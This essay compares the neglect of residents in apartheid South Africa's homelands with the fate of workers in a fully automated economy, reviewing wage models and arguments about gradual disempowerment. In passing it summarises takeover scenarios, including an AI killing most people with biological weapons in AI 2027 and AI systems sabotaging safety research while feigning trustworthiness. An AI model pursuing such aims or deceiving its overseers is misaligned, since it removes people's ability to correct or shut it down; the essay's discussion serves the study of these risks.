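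In the AI 2027 scenario, people realize in 2029 that they are obsolete. Most live on a generous basic income, and some pretend to do their old jobs. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, explains that the timing depends on robots, because a hostile AI could act against people once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

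The table compares the scenario's robot production with the other figures.

| Source | What it covers | Robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers, citing IDC | Humanoids shipped in 2025 | about 18,500 |
| Sellers, citing IDC | Humanoids expected by 2030 | more than 750,000 |
| Denain and Rivière | Humanoids clearly achievable at the end of 2030, after a surge in demand | 1.5 to 3 million |
| Denain and Rivière | Humanoids plausible at the end of 2030, after a surge in demand | 5 to 10 million |
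| AI 2027 | Robots of all types at the end of 2028 | 12 million |

The estimates differ partly because AI 2027 counts simpler robots as well as humanoids. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build other robots. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligent AI plans the expansion and that governments convert existing factories, as they did in the Second World War. Without those assumptions, its dates for the end of human work look several years too early.

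AI systems have already directed people in physical tasks on a very small scale. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Claude could not handle the goods, so it emailed requests to employees of Andon Labs, a testing company, who restocked the shelves. The two companies had arranged this as an experiment, so it is evidence that such work is possible, but not that many people will soon be doing it.

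### Why people might still find work

Employers might still hire people even if machines could do every job better. The theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries, shows why. For example, if a robot can pack 20 boxes or repair 10 pumps in an hour, and a person can pack 10 boxes or repair one pump, the robot is better at both jobs. But if the person packs 10 boxes, the robot has half an hour free to repair five more pumps. The robot's owner gains from hiring the person as long as an hour of the person's time costs less than half an hour of the robot's.

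The economist Daniel Susskind calls one of his three limits to automation the "general equilibrium" limit. As long as the supply of machines is limited, leaving people idle is wasteful, so people specialize in whatever they are least bad at compared with machines.

Susskind's second limit is that people may prefer a human to do something even when a machine could do it better. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet people still prefer to watch other people play. Some customers like a hand-tailored suit because a person made it. A dying patient may want treatment and also the company of someone who can feel for them.

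The third is moral judgment. Many people believe a human should decide whether to send someone to prison or fire a weapon, no matter how well a machine decides.

Susskind thinks all three limits have weaknesses. Tastes can change, and a patient who prefers a human doctor may give up that preference once the machine is much better at saving lives. Restrepo (2025) makes a similar point in *We Won't be Missed*, asking whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Moral objections are also likely to give way if they depend on results, but they are more durable when people believe a human must make the decision whatever the results.

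A preference for human workers and moral objections to replacing them would protect judges, athletes and therapists better than most manual workers. Few customers care whether a person or a robot carried a box through a warehouse or laid a cable. Manual workers would depend mainly on comparative advantage to stay employed, and comparative advantage does not determine how much they earn.

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, argues that people may also keep some jobs because owners of computing power will use it where it is most valuable. Automating work that growth does not depend on may therefore never be worthwhile. His examples include crafts, hospitality and design. Fortune (2026) reported that he had found most jobs are not important enough to automate. This is much less reassuring about pay than about whether jobs will exist, since in Restrepo's model people keep this work partly because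 their wages are too low to justify using a machine.

### Why a wage might not be enough to live on

Suppose the robot in the example costs $8 an hour, including its purchase, electricity and repairs. It packs twice as many boxes as a person, so it does a person's hour of work for $4. No one packing boxes can earn more than $4 an hour, because above that the owner would use another robot. A person repairs only a tenth as many pumps as the robot, so the most they could earn repairing pumps is 80 cents an hour.

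Suppose that food, rent and other necessities cost this worker $3 for every hour they work. At $4 an hour they can live. If the robot's cost then falls to $2 an hour, their pay cannot be more than $1. Comparative advantage still holds, since the owner gains by hiring them at any wage below $1, but the worker would starve on that pay. A minimum wage of $3 would not save their job, because the owner would buy a robot instead. South African sugar growers made a similar choice in the 1970s, when rising pay made machines and weedkiller cheaper than workers.

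The average price of a robot in early 2026 was about $29,600, according to Sellers. A robot bought at that price would cost about $2.50 an hour, before electricity, repairs and supervision, if it worked 4,000 hours a year for three years. No robot on sale can yet replace a typical worker for that long, but once robots are capable and durable enough to do so, their price would soon stop protecting wages.

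Cheap robots might also reduce the cost of living. If they grew food and built houses for much less, the worker might need only 50 cents for every hour worked and could live on a wage of $1 an hour. Prices are less likely to fall for things that robots cannot make more of, such as land, or for energy if data centers and factories compete for it. The outcome depends on whether the price of necessities falls faster than the wage.

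### Why pay might rise before it falls

The $4 ceiling applies only if the owner can get as many robots as they want for $8 an hour. When robots are scarce, companies bid up the price of renting them. If it reaches $60 an hour, a person who does half as much work as a robot can earn up to $30 an hour.

Pay for physical work could therefore rise while AI thinking is cheap and robots are scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If AI systems can design a power plant for almost nothing, more people will want to build one, and builders will be in short supply. As factories then turn out more robots, their rental price falls back toward $8, which lowers wages too.

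Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* shows what the first part of this might look like. In its extreme scenario, the economy is 32 percent larger by 2030. Pay in occupations that mainly involve thinking is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other occupations grows faster than it would have. Workers also move into those other occupations, which would slow pay growth there because former accountants and programmers would be competing for construction jobs.

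In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says he expects wages to rise until automation reaches some threshold and then collapse. Suppose the economy needs 100 kinds of task, and more of one cannot easily make up for less of another. When machines do 50 of them, the remaining tasks limit production, so the people who do them are valuable. When machines do 99, the whole workforce crowds into the last task, which then has more workers than it needs, so an extra worker adds very little. Wages can therefore collapse before machines have taken over every task.

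How long the good years would last depends on how hard physical work is to automate. Roboticists have long observed that many things people do without thinking, such as picking up a cup, are harder for machines than chess or algebra. This observation is called Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds it to Restrepo's model by assuming that physical tasks take far more computing power to automate than office tasks. In its main example, workers keep a substantial share of national income for decades but have lost it by year 100.

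That date depends heavily on the assumptions. In the example, computing power grows by about 22 percent a year, which makes it roughly 485 million times larger after a century. If it doubled every year, it would grow that much in 29 years. But the example also assumes a workforce of only about half a million, and a larger one would take longer to replace. Workers would keep a share of income permanently only if machines could never do the physical tasks, or if computing power stopped growing.

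### What the wage models assume

Restrepo assumes that computers, with the machines they control, can eventually do every kind of work, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Energy and food production are bottlenecks. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people doing it alone would hold back growth.

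Once that has happened, output grows in step with computing power. In Restrepo's formula, the wage of someone who competes with machines is the value of a unit of computing multiplied by the number of units needed to replace that person. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes three units and each unit adds $5 of output, the wage is $15 an hour.

With 100 such workers and 1,000 units of computing, labor receives about 23 percent of income. With a million units, the wage is still $15, but labor's share is about 0.03 percent. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, because when one trading partner is enormous, it makes both goods itself, and its costs set the price the small partner can charge.

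Restrepo nevertheless finds that average wages would be higher than before such AI existed. One explanation is that people could always ignore the machines and keep working for each other, so trading with the machines' owners should not leave them worse off as a group. But this argument works only if they have everything they need for that work, and his model has workers and computing power but no separate supply of land. Real people leaving the machine economy would need fields, buildings and energy, and the history of the reserves shows how little independence people have when they are short of land.

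The wage also stays at $15 only if the computing power needed to replace a worker eventually stops falling, as Restrepo assumes. If better software cut that requirement from three units to one, the wage would fall to $5.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, argues that wages could fall below what people need to live on if artificial general intelligence (AGI), technology that can replace human workers in every task, is developed. Companies could add AI workers far faster than they could add land, factories and other things that workers use, which would reduce the value of each additional worker, human or artificial. But better technology would raise what each worker can produce, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. According to Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Barnett put the chance of wages falling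 below subsistence at about 33 percent within 20 years and 67 percent within a century.

Much of the difference between Barnett and Restrepo comes from how they treat land and other scarce inputs. If the economy can keep expanding everything that work requires, wages can stabilize. If some of those inputs run short, their owners take more of the income and workers take less. Barnett's account is more realistic here, though nobody knows how quickly AI would reduce the need for land and materials.

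Other models predict a collapse for weaker reasons. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, Stiefenhofer (2025) argues that wages fall to zero as companies replace people with AI. But under the wage formula in his first model, the wage rises without limit as the number of workers falls toward zero, because each remaining worker becomes more valuable. He gets a wage of zero only by assuming that human labor no longer contributes anything to production, which is what the model was supposed to show.

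Workers' share of income can also fall while their wages rise. If workers receive 60 percent of an economy worth 100, they have 60, and if their share falls to 30 percent while the economy grows to 400, they have 120. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that a falling labor share accounted for 16 percent of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019. They conclude that more automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialized countries they studied. Their data come from economies in which people still did most of the work, so the findings are weak evidence of what would happen near full automation.

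*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines that stage. In its account, workers' income depends on two opposing changes. The set of tasks that only people can do shrinks, while technology makes people more productive at the tasks that remain. If only 1 percent of tasks still needed people but each person could do a thousand times as much, those people might be very well paid. But workers' income collapses if the tasks disappear faster than productivity grows.

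All of these models are better at describing where an economy might end up than at predicting when it would get there. The economists Benzell and Fradkin argue in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that Restrepo's long-run results may be of little use for predicting the next century. Restrepo estimates the world's computing capacity at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second and a human brain's at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. Eight billion brains together would therefore have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, computers would take between 16 and 23 years to match the brains, and labor could still receive up to half of all income at that point. Someone leaving school now would still be of working age then.

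People with another income could avoid poverty even if wages fell below subsistence. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse under full automation but most people to become much richer, because people can also live on investments and government payments. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in presenting this future as good. Their reasoning is sound for anyone who owns enough shares or land before wages fall. Everyone else would need a government, or whoever controlled the machines, to keep paying them.

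## Would people be kept once their labor was not needed?

A government or the owners of the machines could go on paying people whose work had lost its value, but the homelands give a reason to doubt that they would. Nobody seems to have published the comparison with AI as a full argument. Reconstructed, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Those in power keep a population alive because its labor is worth more than its upkeep, which is what others pay to support people who cannot support themselves.
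2. Machines will make that labor worth less than the upkeep.
3. Nothing else protects the population.
4. Those in power will therefore neglect the population or remove it.

The closest published argument is looser. In *You Will Eat The Bugs*, Woodhouse claims that democracy is impossible where labor is cheap, and that a state with no need for human work would respond only to oligarchs. South Africa counts against the first claim, because it became a democracy in 1994 with mass unemployment and very low farm wages.

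### The premises in South Africa

The need for labor only partly explains why South Africa maintained the homelands. Mining companies valued the reserves as a source of cheap workers, but the state also paid pensions to Africans who were too old to hire and had no effective vote, and it funded homeland governments largely for political reasons. Evans describes the homelands' nominal self-government as the state's substitute for the full representation that African nationalists demanded. A state can therefore keep a population for reasons that have little to do with work, though it may then provide very little.

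The economy stopped needing the work of some residents but not others. Tractors and chainsaws replaced farm and forestry workers, while the mines continued to hire experienced men. The state was already removing people on a large scale in the booming 1960s, without waiting for machines to replace workers, because it could keep a worker and send away his wife, children and parents.

The third premise was nearly true in the new settlements of the 1960s, where people had no vote, no unions and little outside attention. The state gave them huts and rations, and many of their children died. By 1994 the premise was false, because people in the homelands had the vote and equal pensions even though few employers wanted to hire in their districts. Neglect was more closely associated with a lack of leverage than with a lack of jobs.

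The first premise is again too simple when applied to AI, because rich countries support millions of retired people who will never work again. But retired people vote, and most have relatives with jobs. The second premise could become true of nearly everyone, whether in a few years or many decades from now. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. What might protect people varies with who is trying to exclude them.

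### Exclusion by owners and exclusion by AI

In one case, AI systems do what their owners want, and the owners use them to replace everyone else's labor. This resembles South Africa, where white voters and employers decided what happened to other people. In the other case, AI systems pursue their own aims, and the owners lose out along with everyone else.

Apartheid is a poor guide to how AI systems with other aims would treat people whose labor they did not need. P. W. Botha's government depended on conscripts, foreign loans and white voters, and its opponents could put pressure on all three. Such AI systems might need none of them.

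Such systems might not have to break any laws. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become legal persons in 2030 and quickly overtake people in almost all remaining work. Humans become a minority of both consumers and voters. They keep their votes but lose elections, whereas the homeland policy denied Black South Africans a say by making them foreigners.

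### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give two reasons why governments and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in money as taxpayers and workers, and they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting.

Drago and Laine expect AI to remove the first reason in stages. Companies would stop hiring junior office staff and then replace more senior staff. They would no longer have to compete for talented employees, because anyone with enough money could run copies of the best AI. Governments would collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so they would no longer have a financial reason to fund schools, even though many parents might still want human teachers. Some people would keep manual jobs until robots improved.

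Their main evidence is the "resource curse", in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to neglect their people because rulers can live off the resource. The record is mixed, as their own example shows. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

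Neither ruler depended much on his people's labor, so labor cannot explain the difference between them. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine use, found that autocrats with oil money build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. This fits South Africa's history, where leverage mattered more than jobs.

The homeland governments were a small example of the curse. Most of their money came from Pretoria, so they had more reason to please Pretoria, their own officials and the chiefs than to please residents.

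Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone for long once AI could do the work of soldiers and police. A ruler who had bought off the public could stop paying, and AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolt much harder. They find more hope in the example of Norway, which had a stable democracy and an honest bureaucracy before it found oil. Its national fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

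### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even the people at the top could lose control. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, and because they can't function without people. AI would end that dependence, which would then weaken people's ability to steer them.

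About 60 percent of US output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. If AI did the work, most people would have less to spend and therefore less influence over what companies produce. Companies would have strong reasons to switch to AI, since they can copy a system and run it day and night without paying a minimum wage or payroll taxes. People might also stop training for a job before machines could do it, because they expected to lose it.

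Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people live well but have a shrinking share of wealth and little say in how the economy develops. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. The homelands' residents suffered absolute disempowerment. Someone living comfortably on a basic income would suffer only relative disempowerment, as long as the payments continued.

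Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and keep order, and those people can refuse, as police did when they went on strike in the last days of the homelands. Machines that obeyed their owners would have kept working. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began.

Their argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to die out, because the communities that adopted them did worse than others. If AI systems could produce and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology hostile to people could survive without human followers.

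These changes could also reinforce each other. For example, companies that grew rich from AI could lobby for laws that let them replace more people. Even a remedy such as taxing AI to pay everyone an income could cause trouble, because people would rely on a government that no longer needed them. Unemployed South Africans are already partly in this position, since their relief grant will end unless ministers keep extending it.

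*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls a loss of influence permanent only if people have no realistic way to get it back. Letting machines make decisions does not meet this condition by itself, because people can delegate a task and still change the rules later. The homelands did not meet it either. Their residents were badly excluded, but they voted in a national election less than twenty years after the first homeland became "independent".

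### Could everyone lose control?

The main published reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. A few governments and companies would control the leading AI systems. If those systems did as they were told, the people in charge could ask them where events were heading and get an honest answer. Those people would be few enough to make a deal and would have strong reason to avoid losing control. The post therefore finds the problem convincing only if a small group takes power or AI systems have the wrong aims. It guesses that everyone losing power despite obedient AI is about a tenth as likely as either of these.

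Kulveit and colleagues quote a much gloomier estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He gave a 50 percent chance that people gradually hand control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. Both numbers are personal guesses, and nobody has the data to test them.

The reply is persuasive about the people in charge, because few presidents or chief executives would knowingly accept their own removal, however fiercely they compete. It offers little comfort to everyone else, because a secure elite with obedient machines is also what we would see if owners excluded most people.

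### Votes and property

Critics of these arguments often reply that people will still own property and vote. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, if AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax more than half of those wages and give the money to people. Wealth would still become very concentrated, according to the post, because few people own much capital.

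*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems, and applies a similar argument to it. Governments could tax these companies' assets to pay for a basic income. High taxes might discourage AI less than they discourage people, who can choose to work less and enjoy their free time. Voters could go further and ban AI from critical industries, or let AI-run companies grow only if they had a good record.

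Property and voting rights can fail to protect people, as they did in South Africa. The state removed African owners from their farms in the "black spots", and Parliament took African voters in the Cape off the common roll while their labor was still in demand. Both groups were too small a part of the electorate to stop this.

Voters who lost their jobs to AI would be in a much stronger position, because they would probably be the majority. A government would find it hard to take away their votes openly. But as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, elections might continue while mattering less if politicians came to rely on AI systems to write, explain and enforce the law.

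Property would also become riskier to rely on. People who lose their savings today can usually still earn a living. If wages had collapsed, someone whose shares became worthless or were confiscated by the government would have no way to start again.

The countries with the leading AI companies could tax them and pay their own citizens, but most of the world's people live elsewhere and have no vote in those countries. Drago and Laine expect governments to find it hard to extend a basic income to non-citizens, which could lead to "a global caste system based on country of birth". Apartheid's ministers had to invent foreign countries to shed their duties to Black South Africans, but the borders that could exclude people from AI income already exist.

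### What would upkeep cost?

Another reply is that a rich enough economy could support everyone at almost no sacrifice. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, and supporting everyone without work costs 10, or 10 percent of output. If AI and robots raise output fiftyfold to 5,000 and support still costs 10, that is only 0.2 percent of output, a far smaller share than South Africa now spends on grants.

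Drago and Laine worry that countries paying a basic income would fall behind those that did not. How far behind they would fall depends on how much of their output goes to supporting people. Suppose a country that reinvested everything would grow by 30 percent a year, and that spending a tenth of output on support would cut its growth by a tenth, to 27 percent. After twenty years, its economy would be 37 percent smaller than that of a rival that reinvested everything. If support took only 0.2 percent of output, the gap would be less than 1 percent.

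Competition would therefore threaten people's upkeep mainly in the early years, before the economy had grown much. Drago and Laine point to models in which growth becomes fast enough to pay for a widespread basic income only once general-purpose robots arrive. Many office workers could lose their pay before then.

Supporting people might also cost much more than their food and housing, because they take up land and use energy that could have other uses. If businesses in the larger economy could produce another 500 with those resources, supporting people where they live would cost 510, including 10 for food and housing, or about 10 percent of output again. Cutting their rations would save at most 10, while moving them somewhere less valuable could gain up to 500. Owners would then have more reason to remove people than to starve them.

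Even when upkeep is cheap, someone has to be willing to pay for it. People in the resettlement areas went hungry in a country with food to spare. Drago and Laine make a similar point about future wealth, arguing that greed and rivalry between states have no natural limit. If upkeep cost only 0.2 percent, a little goodwill among the people in control would be enough, but the low cost would not create that goodwill.

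### AI that cares about people

If developers managed to build AI systems that cared about people, those systems might support everyone even if no one had leverage over them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that refusing to hand decisions to such systems could be a serious mistake, because human rulers are often selfish and incompetent.

The post also argues that AI is unlikely to remain slightly out of line with human interests for long, because millions of AI systems would be working on the problem. They would either make steady progress or, if their aims were bad enough, sabotage the work while pretending to be trustworthy. This is plausible, but it assumes that the people directing the research want to fix the problem. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each AI system might do its assigned task well while the economy as a whole met people's needs less and less.

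An AI system that served only its owner's wishes would be safe for its owner but dangerous for anyone the owner wanted to exclude. The officials who carried out the 1967 circular on "unproductive" Africans were following instructions, and obedient machines could have carried it out more thoroughly. People would be protected from the owners of AI only if the systems refused some orders or if other people had AI systems of their own. Drago and Laine propose the second, with AI that answers directly to individual users.

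### How the two situations compare

In both situations, people would depend on a government or an elite that no longer needed most of their work. The table compares what they could do about it.

| | Homeland residents | People in an AI economy | Who is better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Part of a large Black majority | Almost everyone, if a few people control AI | People facing AI |
| Demand for their labor | Fell for some groups and not others | Could fall for nearly everyone within a few years | Homeland residents |
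| Allies | Relatives and unions in jobs that employers needed to fill | Perhaps nobody whose work still mattered | Homeland residents |
| Who held power | People who relied on human soldiers, officials and lenders | Owners with automated police, or AI systems | Homeland residents |
| Rights at the start | No effective vote and few rights in towns | Citizenship, and the vote in many countries | People facing AI |
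| Wealth at the start | Small plots, livestock and some savings | Homes, pensions and shares, very unevenly spread | People facing AI |
| Possible cost of upkeep | A heavy cost for a middle-income economy | A tiny share of a much larger one, unless land is scarce | People facing AI |

The loss of allies may be the most serious difference. Family ties and racial laws gave South African unions a common cause with people in the homelands. Automation would instead exclude people according to their skills. Electricians might still earn high wages after accountants had lost their jobs, and the electricians might bargain only for themselves.

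A sudden loss of demand for labor would remove the electricians' leverage too, but almost everyone would face the same problem at once, while they still had votes and savings. If demand fell slowly, groups might lose their jobs one by one while the majority still felt safe. A slow decline would resemble the homelands more closely, though it would leave more time to act.

Whether the rulers were human would also matter. Apartheid ended partly because enough white South Africans became ashamed of it, tired of isolation or decided that it had no future. The owners of AI might change their minds in the same way. If AI systems themselves held power, the outcome would depend on whether their aims gave any weight to people's suffering.

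### Bargaining while people are still needed

People could most easily defend the advantages they have now while their work was still valuable. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, argues that governments should pass such taxes before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. The paper overstates its case by listing Oman among resource-rich states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the steep fall in child deaths there, but its argument about timing does not depend on that example.

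*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes nearly the opposite view of timing, arguing that if the problem develops slowly, people will later understand it better and have more capable AI to help solve it. This makes sense as advice about research but is weaker as advice about politics, because by then people could understand the problem and no longer be able to influence what is done about it.

South Africa offers some evidence that people can keep what they have gained after losing the bargaining power that helped them gain it. Black workers used their importance to employers to help win the vote for everyone. The gold mines then cut about four fifths of their jobs, but former miners and their families kept the vote, and the elderly among them kept their pensions. However, South Africa still depends on millions of workers and the taxes they pay, so its experience doesn't show what would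 happen in a country that needed almost no workers.

The same history also gives a reason not to rely on strikes alone. In 1987, the men waiting outside the mines' recruiting offices weakened the strike by competing for jobs. In an AI economy, former office workers could weaken any strike in the same way by competing for the remaining physical jobs.

Pay for physical work might rise for a time before it fell, which could tempt workers to settle for high wages. Those wages would end with the job, while ownership or a legal right to income could last longer. Stiefenhofer suggests a basic income, taxes on AI capital, and public or cooperative ownership of AI. Broad ownership seems the hardest of these to reverse, because a new government could cut a payment in one budget, but to undo ownership it would have to take shares away from millions of people. The fate of the black spots shows that a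 government could still do this if the owners had no vote, so ownership and the vote work best together.

Drago and Laine would also try to prolong the period of dependence by building AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. This reverses the plan of the Afrikaner purists of the 1940s, who wanted machines to end white South Africa's dependence on Black workers. Both plans rest on the belief that people whose work is needed are hard to ignore.

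Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI, such as restricting its right to own assets, would mostly gain time. Such limits cost money, and companies would look for ways around them. Countries that adopted them alone might fall behind those that did not, so the limits would need wide international support.

People would also have to organize before most of them had lost anything. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they might, because the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause major political conflict. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides toward disaster without serious opposition. South Africa's history partly supports his view, since the state's policies created many of its opponents. But the Mpondo revolt of 1960 failed, and another 34 years passed before the first democratic election.

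A bargain with AI systems that had aims of their own would be much harder to secure. If such systems needed human workers for ten more years, they would have a reason to treat those workers well during that time. They could promise to continue afterward, but no one could enforce the promise. People would therefore have to use the period of dependence to keep control of the systems. They would have to insist on the power to inspect the systems, correct their aims and shut them down, and refuse to hand over the mines, power plants and robot factories until there was good reason to trust them.
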